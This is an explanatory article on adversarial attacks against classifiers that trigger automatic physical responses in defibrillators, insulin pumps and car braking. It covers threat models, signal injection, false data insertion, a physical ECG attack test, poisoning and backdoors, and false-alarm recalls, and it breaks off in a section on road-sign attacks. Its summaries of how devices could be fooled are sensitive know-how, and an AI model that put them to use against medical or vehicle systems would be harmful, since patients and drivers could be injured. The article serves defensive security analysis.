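# Adversarial attacks on sensor-based classifiers that control automatic responses

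## How a classifier comes to control an automatic response

Some machines read a sensor, sort the reading into a category and act on the result without waiting for a person. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart whose rhythm it has classed as dangerous, and a car with automatic emergency braking slows for an obstacle before the driver reacts. Engineers call this a closed-loop system because it senses a process, acts on it and then senses the result. The classifier is the part that assigns a reading to a category, such as "seizure" or "stop sign", and the automatic response is the physical action its output triggers.

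An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to the sensor input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier choose the wrong category. The system may then respond when it shouldn't, or fail to respond when it should. Researchers first found this weakness in software that controls nothing physical. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004; in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct misleading inputs for neural networks. A wrong category in a closed loop can do far more harm than a misfiled email, and how much depends on what lies between the classifier and the machinery it controls.

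### One pass through the loop

The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) contains every part of the loop in one small device. It monitors the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, for dangerously fast rhythms and ends them with pacing pulses or a shock. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes this sequence from inside the company that makes the device.

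The physical process is the beating heart, and the sensor is a set of electrodes that pick up its voltage. Signal-processing circuits amplify and filter the voltage so that the device counts the wave that marks a ventricular beat and ignores others, such as the T wave, which the heart produces as it recovers electrically. The circuits also adjust their sensitivity as the signal grows or shrinks, and they disregard input for a fraction of a second after each beat. The output is a series of intervals between beats.

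The classifier compares each of those intervals with a rate threshold that the physician has programmed and marks it fast or slow. Once eight of the last ten intervals are fast, and the fast rhythm has lasted for a programmed time, the device also checks whether the rhythm began abruptly, whether it is regular, and how closely the electrical waveform matches a stored template of the patient's normal beat. These checks separate ventricular tachycardia, which may need treatment, from fast rhythms that arise above the ventricles, as in exercise or atrial fibrillation, for which a shock is usually inappropriate.

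A decision rule then turns the category into a command. In this design, the device delivers therapy unless the checks give a reason to withhold it, and a ventricle beating faster than the atrium overrides any such reason. The actuator carries out the command by pacing the heart or by charging a capacitor and delivering a shock. The device then resumes sensing, and its next reading reflects the effect of its own action on the heart.

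Each stage works only on what the previous stage passes along, so an early mistake affects the later stages even without an attacker. *A Contemporary Review of Subcutaneous and Extravascular Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Jalil, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) reports an inappropriate shock rate of 9.8% at one year for a newer type of ICD whose lead lies beneath the breastbone. The most common cause was that the device counted P waves, which come from the atria, as ventricular beats. Devices with a lead under the skin make a similar mistake with T waves. For those devices, adding a signal filter before the rhythm classification cut the risk of inappropriate shocks by more than half in a study of 1,984 patients.

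Other systems work the same way. Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and a pump. Current systems forecast glucose, most often 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and commonly adjust delivery every five minutes, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026). *GlucOS* (2024), which proposes an architecture for safer insulin systems, points out that insulin can't be removed from the body once it is delivered. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes responsive brain stimulation, an epilepsy treatment that recognises patterns in brain recordings that precede a seizure and delivers a burst of stimulation to stop it. Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to judge whether the car is about to hit something, and applies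 the brakes if it is.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier produces a false positive when it reports a condition that is absent, and a false negative when it misses one that is present. In the ICD, a false positive can lead to a shock during a harmless rhythm, and a false negative can leave a lethal rhythm untreated.

The balance between the two depends on a threshold, the value at which the output flips from one category to the other. The ICD's template check, for example, computes how well the current waveform matches the patient's normal one, and classifies the rhythm as one to leave alone if the match is above the threshold, nominally 94%. If the physician raises the threshold, fewer rhythms pass as normal. The device then catches more ventricular tachycardias (its sensitivity rises) but also treats more harmless rhythms (its specificity falls), while lowering the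 threshold has the opposite effects.

The most sensitive setting is not always best, even though a missed lethal rhythm can kill within minutes. Zanker and colleagues cite MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial funded by the manufacturer. Conventional programming in that trial treated rhythms from 170 beats per minute, while one alternative only monitored at that rate and treated from 200. The alternative led to fewer inappropriate therapies and perhaps fewer deaths. Newer devices can also treat inappropriately. In one study of 299 patients that Jalil and colleagues summarise, the ICD detected every episode of ventricular fibrillation, the most lethal rhythm, but the rate of inappropriate therapy was 10.4% at one year.

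Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information, such as the signal from a second electrode in the atrium, which lets the device compare the two chambers. The benefit of the second electrode is uncertain, though, as *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* describes the existing comparisons as limited and inconclusive.

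A regression model, which predicts a number instead of a category, becomes part of a classifier when a threshold on its output decides the response. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian expert statement, describes a commercial insulin system that forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes and suspends delivery if it expects a value of 80 mg/dL or less. The forecaster and its threshold together form a classifier because they turn the forecast into a yes-or-no decision about suspending delivery.

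The effect of a forecasting error therefore depends on how close the true value is to the limit that triggers the response. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) reports both the average size of the error for a set of glucose models under attack and the share of normal readings that the models pushed into the "high" category. Without any attack, the models' typical error was about 18 mg/dL. If a pump has a suspension limit of 80 mg/dL, an error of that size can stop it when the true value will be 90, but not when it will be 150.

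### Why a small chosen change succeeds where noise fails

Picture every possible sensor reading as a point in space, with one dimension for each number in the reading. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change that someone has chosen so that the point crosses a boundary and the classifier gives a wrong output. An evasion attack uses such changes while a trained model is in operation and leaves the model itself alone. (How an attacker gets the change into the reading, by disturbing the sensor or by falsifying its data, is a separate matter.)

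Engineers design classifiers to tolerate sensor noise, but a classifier that tolerates noise can still fail under a deliberate change of the same size. For example, a classifier might multiply each input value by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. A deliberate change can shift every value slightly in the direction that raises the total, so the small shifts add up. Random noise pushes some values up and others down, so most of its effect cancels. With n input values, the deliberate change has roughly √n times the effect of random noise of equal size, which is a factor of 10 for a hundred values and about 50 for a small colour image with 2,700 values. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that the same relation holds for more complicated classifiers, provided that the boundary between classes curves only gently.

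In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the gap on images of exactly that size. They trained networks to tell pairs of German traffic signs apart, and for the median pair the network was right on 98.5% of test images. But a small chosen change flipped the network's answer on 77% of the images. The team then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to twice the size of the chosen one. At least one random change succeeded on only 0.36% of those images. When the random changes were up to ten times the size of the chosen one, the figure rose to 36%.

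That last number is higher than expected for a perfectly flat boundary, which tenfold noise should almost never cross in 2,000 tries. Real boundaries presumably bend, or come closer in some directions than the attack found. Even so, a maker who tests a classifier by adding random noise to recordings may well find nothing wrong with it.

Researchers still dispute why the boundaries lie so close to ordinary inputs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation. One standard image network in the study classified almost 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but none reliably once small adversarial changes were allowed. The images it confidently assigned to any one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural photographs of the same class occupy perhaps 10 or 20.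 A region that fills nearly the whole space passes close to almost every point in it, so any image has a wrong class nearby. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better. This correlation fits the hypothesis, but the causal argument rests on a simplified model.

Other researchers look at what networks learn. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) favours the view that networks learn statistical patterns that predict the category well but mean nothing to a person, and that a slight change can disturb these patterns. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points to compression, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that a change aimed at one concept also affects others. The paper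 shows in synthetic settings that this is enough to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that compression may even be the primary cause, but acknowledges that the field has no consensus.

Both accounts would explain why an input built to fool one model often fools another trained separately for the same task. This matters for the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker knows, can alter and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the misleading input on a substitute model and then uses it on the real one, so keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection.

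How far this applies to a particular device depends on how the device classifies its input. The ICD described above uses rules written by engineers and reduces the heartbeat to a few measurements before it decides. With so few values, the √n advantage mostly disappears, although a wholly false signal could still mislead the device. Commercial insulin systems also use established types of control algorithm, which need not contain a neural network. Their exact forecasting methods are often confidential, so *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on a published neural network instead. Such results show a weakness in a type of model, but they do not establish whether a patient's pump shares it.

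### Who has the last word

Systems can differ in what happens between the classifier's output and the action. Some only advise. Wiedeman and Wang propose this role for heart-signal classifiers, which would flag abnormal or doubtful recordings for a clinician to review. Other systems prepare an action and carry it out after a person approves, and a few act without human approval.

The software may be nearly identical in all these cases. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022), a review of ten systems for giving fluids to patients, notes that how the hardware is connected can make the difference. An advisory system becomes autonomous if someone connects it to a sensor and a pump, or removes the approval step.

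A system is fully closed-loop only if it acts on its own. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, includes automatic adjustment in response to a sensor in its definition. Where a person must approve the action, a wrong classification cannot move the actuator by itself, and the person can refuse, wait, or take a second measurement. Entering information is different from approving an action. Users of nearly all automated insulin systems still enter the carbohydrates they eat, but the pump makes its routine adjustments without asking them.

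Published work uses the label "closed-loop" more loosely. The review by Avital and colleagues has the term in its title but covers systems of all three degrees, and many experiments described as closed-loop involve devices that wait for approval. In attack studies, too, a person may have to approve the response. Elnawawy and colleagues, for example, simulate a system that connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a neural network, but an app recommends the dose and the patient must approve it before the pump delivers anything. A successful attack on this system produces a dangerous recommendation, which becomes a dangerous dose only if the patient approves it.

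That step may offer less protection than it appears to. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) warned that attackers could manipulate clinical systems even with a human in the loop. The FDA guidance lists automation bias, the tendency to believe automated output without checking it, as a hazard of automation. A patient who approves doses several times a day from an app that is nearly always right has little reason to question the next one.

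## Ways of altering what a sensor reports

To make a pump deliver an overdose or a car fail to brake, an attacker has to get a misleading input to the classifier. The four ways to do this require very different access, but discussions often fail to distinguish them.

- A **computed perturbation** is an adversarial perturbation that someone works out mathematically against a model.
- An **altered scene** is a real change to whatever is in front of the sensor, such as a sticker on a road sign. The sensor works properly and reports what is there.
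- An **induced signal** arises when sound, light or radio waves from outside disturb the sensor's electronics, so that the reading no longer matches the quantity it is supposed to measure.
- **Inserted data** is a false value that enters after the sensor has taken its measurement, somewhere on the way to the classifier.

"Computed perturbation" describes how an attacker chose the change, while the other three terms describe where the change enters. An attacker can therefore combine it with the others, for example by computing a pattern and printing it on an object. An attacker can also alter a scene or insert a false value without computing the change.

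The two main reference works divide the subject differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy, starts from the model and sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. An evasion attack requires control over the inputs of a model in use, which all four methods provide in principle. The taxonomy singles out physical attacks, such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, but doesn't otherwise distinguish ways of altering the input.

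*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) defines an out-of-band signal injection attack as one that manipulates an interface never meant for communication and causes a mismatch between a physical property and its digital value. The attack doesn't change the property itself. Using radio waves to change what a microphone records fits this definition, but heating a temperature sensor with a flame does not, because the sensor then correctly reports heat. Sending false messages over a device's wireless link doesn't fit either, because cryptography can protect a digital link, but it can't authenticate the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical signal. Induced signals therefore need their own defences.

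Some cases fall between the categories. Misleading reflections sent to a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, are false signals of the type the sensor is built to receive, so they fit best with altered scenes.

### What access the attacker needs

Most experiments with computed perturbations assume that the attacker can deliver them, because the researcher edits a recording directly. Their main assumption is about how much the attacker knows about the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe full (white-box) knowledge of the model as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, since the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or have data similar to the training data. Black-box attacks are easiest to imagine against an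 online service that answers anyone's queries, whereas an implanted device does not answer queries from strangers.

Real attackers seem to prefer simpler methods. The NIST taxonomy describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 of them as adversarial, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing changes to them. A face recognition service used by US state agencies detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, including some that used masks or videos of other people. The taxonomy's other real-world examples come from malware detection and email protection, and none of the systems described here controls a physical response.

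Altering the scene requires the least access, since the attacker only has to place something where the sensor will encounter it. It is hard to do reliably because the altered object has to keep misleading the classifier at different distances, angles and light levels. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) covers 21 papers on attacks that work through a vehicle's surroundings and aim to make the whole system fail. Attacks on image processing were the most common, and most were carried out in simulation.

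Researchers usually assume that an attacker who induces signals, for example by radio interference with a cardiac device, can get near the device but can't touch it. When Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote their survey, all the openly published demonstrations had taken place in laboratories. In a newer review, *SoK* (2025), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues rate published attacks by range, cost, equipment size and the knowledge they require. Radio-wave attacks generally have a short range, need bulky and expensive equipment, and depend on knowing the particular sensor. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack, which may exaggerate how practical it is.

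Disturbing a reading is much easier than making the sensor report a chosen value. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen distinguish injections that only disturb a measurement from those that reproduce a waveform the attacker chose. An attacker needs the second kind to deliver a computed perturbation, but the first may be enough to make a device withhold a response.

Inserting false data gives an attacker the most control over the reported value but requires access to the system itself. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that monitor patients, including a glucose predictor. They assume the attacker can write false values into the data sent from the sensor to a phone app, and can read the patient's other data on the phone to keep those values plausible. They cite reports that some connected medical sensors encrypt their transmissions weakly or not at all. Their experiments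 alter recorded patient data, so they show the possible effects of such access but not how easy it is to gain. This attack should be much harder on a device that properly authenticates its communication.

### A physical test with heart signals

A perturbation that works in software may fail once it has to pass through real electronics. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied whether perturbations could fool an electrocardiogram (ECG) classifier when added to a heart signal as a device records it. They lacked the equipment for a physical test, so they simulated the obstacles in software, including imperfect timing and the filters that ECG devices apply. The attack succeeded 99.64% of the time in these simulations.

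Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, then tried a physical version. They trained a neural network to sort heartbeats into five classes, with 93.4% accuracy, and computed perturbations meant to make any heartbeat look like one of two abnormal types. In software these worked 65.4% and 56.2% of the time. The team then added the perturbations, through a wired connection, to the signal from a healthy volunteer. They made ten two-minute recordings for each type, with 40 attempts in each recording. The attack produced an average of only about five extra false beats per recording for one type and three for the other.

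Without interference, the classifier already mislabelled about 8% of the volunteer's heartbeats, or roughly twelve in two minutes. The attack therefore added fewer false beats of the intended type than the classifier produced by itself. The two studies used different classifiers and methods, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but the drop within the second study is large even without that comparison.

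Ono and colleagues considered who might have a motive, including patients, hospital staff, device manufacturers and insurers. They concluded that the attack requires hospital personnel with physical access to the device and insider knowledge of the classifier. Their own attacks rarely succeeded even with full knowledge of the model, so they expected an outsider to do worse. They noted that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious. The system they considered sends its results to healthcare providers, and the likely motive was fraud. The study doesn't test a device that treats the heart automatically.

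### Faults and earlier tampering

Loose electrodes, patient movement and sensor drift can cause errors that look just like an attack. *KnowSafe* (2023), a study of simulated insulin systems, uses the same altered values to represent both. Its simulations freeze the glucose reading or shift it up or down. The program doesn't need to distinguish a broken sensor from a deliberate change, and the effect on the patient is the same in either case.

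Faults and attacks differ in how the error is selected. *KnowSafe* drew start times and durations at random across 17,640 simulations of 20 patients, which is sensible for studying faults because they occur regardless of their consequences. An attacker can wait for the moment when an error does most harm, so a low rate of harm in random trials is weak evidence about the harm from a deliberate attack. Similarly, the NIST taxonomy covers only adversarial use and excludes ordinary design flaws and inaccuracy.

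Tampering during training, which NIST calls poisoning, changes the model instead of the input. The attacker might control some of the training data, its labels or the training code. A poisoned model remains faulty until someone repairs or replaces it, whereas a model works as before once an evasion attack ends. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to react to a particular pattern and later supplies that pattern in the input. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines a hardware counterpart, in which someone modifies a sensor's circuits in advance so that it responds to a physical trigger. The resulting disturbance resembles an induced signal, but the attacker needs access to the hardware much earlier.

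### When nobody is attacking

Flashing emergency lights are an example of how hard it can be to tell a fault from an attack. Tesla cars with Autopilot engaged have hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. Driver distraction was a primary cause, but in *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) asked whether the lights might also disrupt the software that detects objects in camera images.

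Researchers filmed cars fitted with emergency lights, using cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance systems, and ran four widely used object detectors on the footage. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and the system ignores objects that score below a threshold. In video from a Tesla Model 3, the scores for a parked car stayed above 0.9 while its emergency lights were off. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell in time with the flashing and at times dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, a detector's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

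The team also compared 14 flashing patterns from two sets of lights. With one set, a detector lost the car in few frames, but with the other its confidence was below 0.4 in about a fifth of them. Tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame and might have made up for the missed detections, didn't help. In recordings made from daylight into night, confidence fell only when the emergency lights were on and there was too little ambient light.

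These results come from detectors running on recorded video, not cars on the road. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and acknowledge that the crashes may have had other causes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights.

Caracetamol, the proposed remedy, keeps the original detector and adds a second copy trained on images with artificial emergency lights. Another network removes the glare from the image before the second copy processes it, and a final step merges the detections. On two of the detectors, this raised the average confidence for cars by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33, while running at 30 to 50 frames per second. Existing methods for removing glare were too slow or made little difference to detection.

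These gains might be smaller on unfamiliar footage, because the test footage came from a collection of YouTube videos that also supplied about 1,000 training images for the glare remover. The team's five measures also all assess confidence in detections. None counts false detections, and extra ones would matter for a car that brakes by itself.

Under the definitions above, the lights are an altered scene, because the camera receives visible light, as it should, and nobody computes an input to fool a model. The lights are a safety fault if a fire crew switches them on and an attack if someone uses them to confuse passing cars, though the images and the detector's errors may be identical. The label can affect who deals with the problem. Tesla told the researchers that it appreciated the information, but that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its bug bounty programme, which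 pays people for reporting security flaws.

### When the reading is true

A sensor can also correctly report a state that someone has deliberately caused. The threat model of *GlucOS*, the insulin system designed for safety, assumes that nobody attacks the glucose sensor or pump, but it includes someone who controls the carbohydrates in the user's food, for instance at a restaurant. The sensor accurately reports the resulting change in the user's glucose, and this is not an attack on the sensor by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's definition.

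Whether the classifier makes a mistake depends on what it has to decide. If it only has to recognise that glucose is high now, its answer is correct when glucose really is high. If it has to forecast glucose, a meal chosen to make the forecast wrong could do so even though the readings are true. That would be an evasion attack through an altered scene, with the patient's body as the scene. A person who steps in front of a car to make it brake doesn't cause a classification error, because someone really is in the road and the car should stop.

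Authentication and shielding can't defend against this case, because they protect only the accuracy of the reading, and here the system mishandles an accurate reading.

### What "small" means

Definitions of adversarial perturbations usually require the change to be small, but how size is measured depends on the type of data. For images, researchers commonly treat the change as a list of numbers δ, one for each pixel value, and summarise it with a norm. This can be the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, √(Σδᵢ²). Both are easy to calculate, but neither matches human vision very well. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives the example of rotating an image, which changes many pixels and so produces a large norm, even though the image looks much the same to a person.

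The mismatch is worse for heart signals because people see an ECG as a curve and pay attention to its shape. Chen and colleagues displayed the same two sets of numbers as grey-scale images and as line graphs, and the difference between the sets was much more obvious in the graphs. They therefore measured how unevenly a change varies from one point to the next. Shifting the whole trace up by a constant amount scores zero, since the shape stays the same. A jagged change scores high even if each value moves only slightly.

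In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), smooth changes to the recordings caused a network to misclassify 74% of them. Clinical specialists then tried to tell original recordings from altered ones, using 100 pairs made with the smooth method and 100 made with a standard image-style method. They found the smooth alterations significantly harder to identify.

A glucose reading is a single number, so an attacker has no image or curve in which to hide a change. *ROAST* treats a false value as acceptable if it is physiologically feasible and evades detection. The value may be far from the true one, although near a pump's suspension limit even a small error is enough. A reading that would be normal after a meal meets this standard even if the patient hasn't eaten and the true value is much lower. Genuine readings also vary widely. Elnawawy and colleagues analysed the records of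 12 people with diabetes, and one standard statistical test marked an average of about 12% of the data as outliers, while another marked about 3%. Many of these values may be real and medically important, so a system can't discard every unusual reading.

The claim that a human wouldn't notice an attack comes from research on images, where a person could compare the picture with the classifier's answer. It means little for an implanted defibrillator or a pump that adjusts insulin overnight, because nobody is looking at the signal. An attacker can use a change that any specialist would spot, as long as the device's own checks accept it. But large changes hindered the attack in the physical ECG experiment, because the software that separates heartbeats began to count beats that weren't there. Even a patient who does look at a false glucose value may find it reasonable, especially when pressed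 for time. The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, with no requirement that the change be small.

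## Wrongly triggered and wrongly withheld responses

A false sensor reading harms a patient or driver only through what the machine then does or fails to do. A response is wrongly triggered when the true state did not require it, as when a defibrillator shocks a patient whose fast heart rhythm is harmless. It is wrongly withheld when the true state required it but the system never started it or stopped it too early, as when a defibrillator fails to deliver a needed shock or a pump stops delivering insulin.

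Wrongly triggered and wrongly withheld responses correspond to false positives and false negatives only when a positive result means "act", as it does for the main rhythm detector in an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). Other classifiers in the same systems determine when to withhold a response, so a false positive from one of them can block a response that was needed.

| Classifier | What a positive means | Effect of a false positive | Effect of a false negative |
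|---|---|---|---|
| ICD rhythm detector | The rhythm is dangerous | An unneeded shock | A dangerous rhythm goes untreated |
| ICD template check | The heartbeat looks normal | The device may withhold a needed shock | The device may give an unneeded shock |
| Low-glucose forecast in a pump | Glucose will soon be too low | The pump withholds needed insulin | The pump delivers insulin when it should have stopped |
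| Blockage detector in a pump | Insulin can't get through | The pump withholds needed insulin | Insulin fails to arrive, and no alarm sounds |

The blockage detector fits the usual scheme worst, because both of its errors leave the patient with too little insulin. A false positive from the low-glucose forecast can be called either a wrongly triggered suspension or a wrongly withheld dose, depending on whether the response is taken to be the suspension or the insulin. Naming the harm after the treatment avoids this confusion, since the patient's concern is whether the insulin arrives.

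### Blockages that were not there

In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report based on the regulator's notice, the pumps could raise a blockage alarm when nothing was blocking the flow. They then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026 the manufacturer, Tandem Diabetes, had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies entries from the FDA's database, dates the recall to 11 November and lists it as Class I, the most serious kind.

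Nobody attacked these pumps. Suspending delivery makes sense when a blockage is real, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway and the alarm prompts the user to fix the problem. When the alarm is false, the pump itself cuts off the supply. A short interruption may do little harm, but repeated alarms can raise blood glucose far enough to put someone in hospital if the user doesn't deal with them promptly. The pump can stop without human approval but needs a person to start again, which is a poor arrangement for someone who is asleep. (The 1,248 injuries are a count of reports. Turning them into a risk per user would take the number of pumps in use and the time people spent wearing them.)

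An earlier recall of the same pump involved the small motor that makes it vibrate for alerts, which plays no part in delivering insulin. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, the software monitors the electric current through this motor. If the current seemed out of range, the pump signaled a malfunction, stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. Some pumps did this when the motor was fine, so a false positive stopped the treatment and removed the glucose readings that would have revealed the consequences. Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by 4 November 2025, and it offered a software update.

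A fault detector can withhold treatment even when it correctly detects a fault. Recall Atlas also lists a 2025 recall of other Tandem pumps, in which certain speakers could malfunction, silencing the audible alerts and stopping the insulin. The FDA notice advised users who saw this malfunction to switch to a backup method of delivery. Users still need insulin when a speaker fails, although the fault is serious in a device that relies on alarms. Not every pump problem requires stopping the insulin. According to the FDA record of a much smaller recall, of 85 units, users were told to turn off the feature that adjusts insulin automatically, and the pump would then keep delivering insulin according to the user's programmed profile.

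These recalls mean that a threat model has to consider more classifiers. A security review of an insulin pump might focus on the glucose sensor and on overdoses, and a dosing limit is a sensible protection against overdoses. But it doesn't help a patient whose pump has stopped, and any monitor that can stop delivery can withhold treatment.

### Shocks that were correct but unnecessary

A classifier can also be right about the patient's condition and still trigger a treatment that the patient didn't need. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, a review of complications from heart implants, describes a shock as appropriate if it responds to a ventricular rhythm that meets the device's programmed criteria. Some of those rhythms would have stopped on their own. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that in one arm of the PainFREE Rx II trial, 34% of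 the fast ventricular rhythms that the devices detected ended while the capacitor was still charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. The devices had detected these rhythms correctly, but immediate treatment would have been unnecessary.

Unneeded shocks are distressing and may be dangerous. The review of complications cites the MADIT-II trial, in which patients who had received an inappropriate shock had twice the risk of death from any cause. The shocks may not explain the whole difference, because atrial fibrillation makes inappropriate shocks more likely and may itself worsen a patient's outlook. Another study in the review gives some support to this explanation. Patients who received multiple shocks because of atrial fibrillation had a worse prognosis, but patients who received shocks because of a failed lead did not. If the shocks themselves caused most of the harm, one would expect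 a worse prognosis in both groups.

### Acting at once, counting and remembering

Designers can shift the balance between the two harms without changing the classifier, by choosing how its successive outputs trigger a response. The simplest rule acts on a single detection. It rarely misses anything that persists, but one mistaken reading can trigger a response. A counting rule requires several of the last n readings to agree, so isolated false alarms have no effect, but it may respond late or never. A memory rule stores a detection and acts on it later, even if the sensor no longer detects the object. Like the single-detection rule, it errs toward wrongly triggered responses, because later readings don't cancel the stored one.

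ICDs count fast heartbeats to decide when to respond. The Boston Scientific device described earlier first looks for eight fast intervals out of ten, while devices in trials of other programming have required 12 fast beats out of 16, 18 out of 24, or 30 out of 40. At 182 beats per minute, a threshold used in one of these trials, 12 beats take about four seconds and 30 take about ten. Doctors feared that patients would faint during the longer wait, but *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that fainting caused by the heart rhythm was no more common with 18 out of 24 than in an earlier trial with 12 out of 16.

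That comparison was between separate trials, but randomised evidence supports it. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* cites several randomised trials in which longer detection times and higher rate thresholds, like those in MADIT-RIT, reduced inappropriate therapy. Patients whose devices had the higher thresholds did not faint significantly more often. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* gives inappropriate shock rates of 13% to 17% for older trials, compared with 5% and 3% for two later trials designed to reduce unnecessary therapy. Patients and devices may also have differed between those trials, so the counting rules probably don't explain the whole difference.

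Waiting works well here because a lethal rhythm usually persists. Under the counting rule, the shock still comes, only a few seconds later, and many brief episodes end during the wait. A car has less time to spare. At 30 mph it travels more than 13 metres every second, so waiting for agreement uses up distance it may need to brake.

### Five windows

A hypothetical detector that examines five successive windows of sensor data illustrates the trade-off. Each window has a 0.5 probability of missing a real event and a 0.01 probability of raising a false alarm when there is no event. The example assumes that the windows are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the probability of an error in another.

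If the system acts on any one detection, it misses an event only when all five windows miss it. The probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. It avoids a false trigger only when all five windows stay quiet, so the probability of a false trigger is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. For a rule that requires at least k detections in n windows, each with detection probability p, the probability of a response is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

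where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j windows from n. To get the rate of false triggers, p is the false alarm probability, 0.01. To get the rate of missed events, p is the probability of detecting a real event, 0.5, and the result is subtracted from 1.

| Rule | Missed events, independent windows | False triggers, independent windows | Missed events, windows that err together | False triggers, windows that err together |
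|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 3.1% | 4.9% | 50% | 1% |
| Two of five | 18.8% | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| Three of five | 50% | 0.001% | 50% | 1% |

If the windows are independent, the any-one rule lets a very poor detector catch almost 97% of events. But the rule's false trigger rate of 4.9% applies to every group of five windows, so a system that examined a new group every five minutes would act for no reason about 14 times a day. Under the three-of-five rule, it would do so about once a year, but it would miss half of all real events.

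The last two columns replace independence with the opposite extreme, in which all five windows are right or wrong together, as could happen with a loose electrode. During a real event, either every window detects it or none does, so the miss rate is 50% whichever rule the designer chose. The false-trigger rate doesn't depend on the rule either. For the three-of-five rule, it is about a thousand times higher than the independent calculation predicts, because five identical answers carry no more information than one.

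Most real systems lie in between. Successive windows come from the same sensor and pass through the same classifier, so some errors will cluster even without an attack. Engineers can measure this clustering in recordings of normal use and adjust their calculations.

Measurements from normal use don't carry over to a deliberate attack. A sticker on a road sign is there in every frame, and its designer wanted it to work from many distances and angles, so errors in different windows tend to occur together. An attack can also change the error rate within each window, so an error probability of 0.5 in normal use may be close to 1 when an attacker chooses the input. Attackers can also choose whichever harm the response rule makes easier to cause. If a system responds to any single detection, an attacker will find it hard to suppress the response but can trigger it with one false detection.

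### Altered signs and four commercial cars

Road-sign recognition is a rare case in which researchers have both tested products on sale and worked out how a rule applied over time affects an attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Earlier papers had mostly tested such attacks on academic models, though two had each included one commercial car model.

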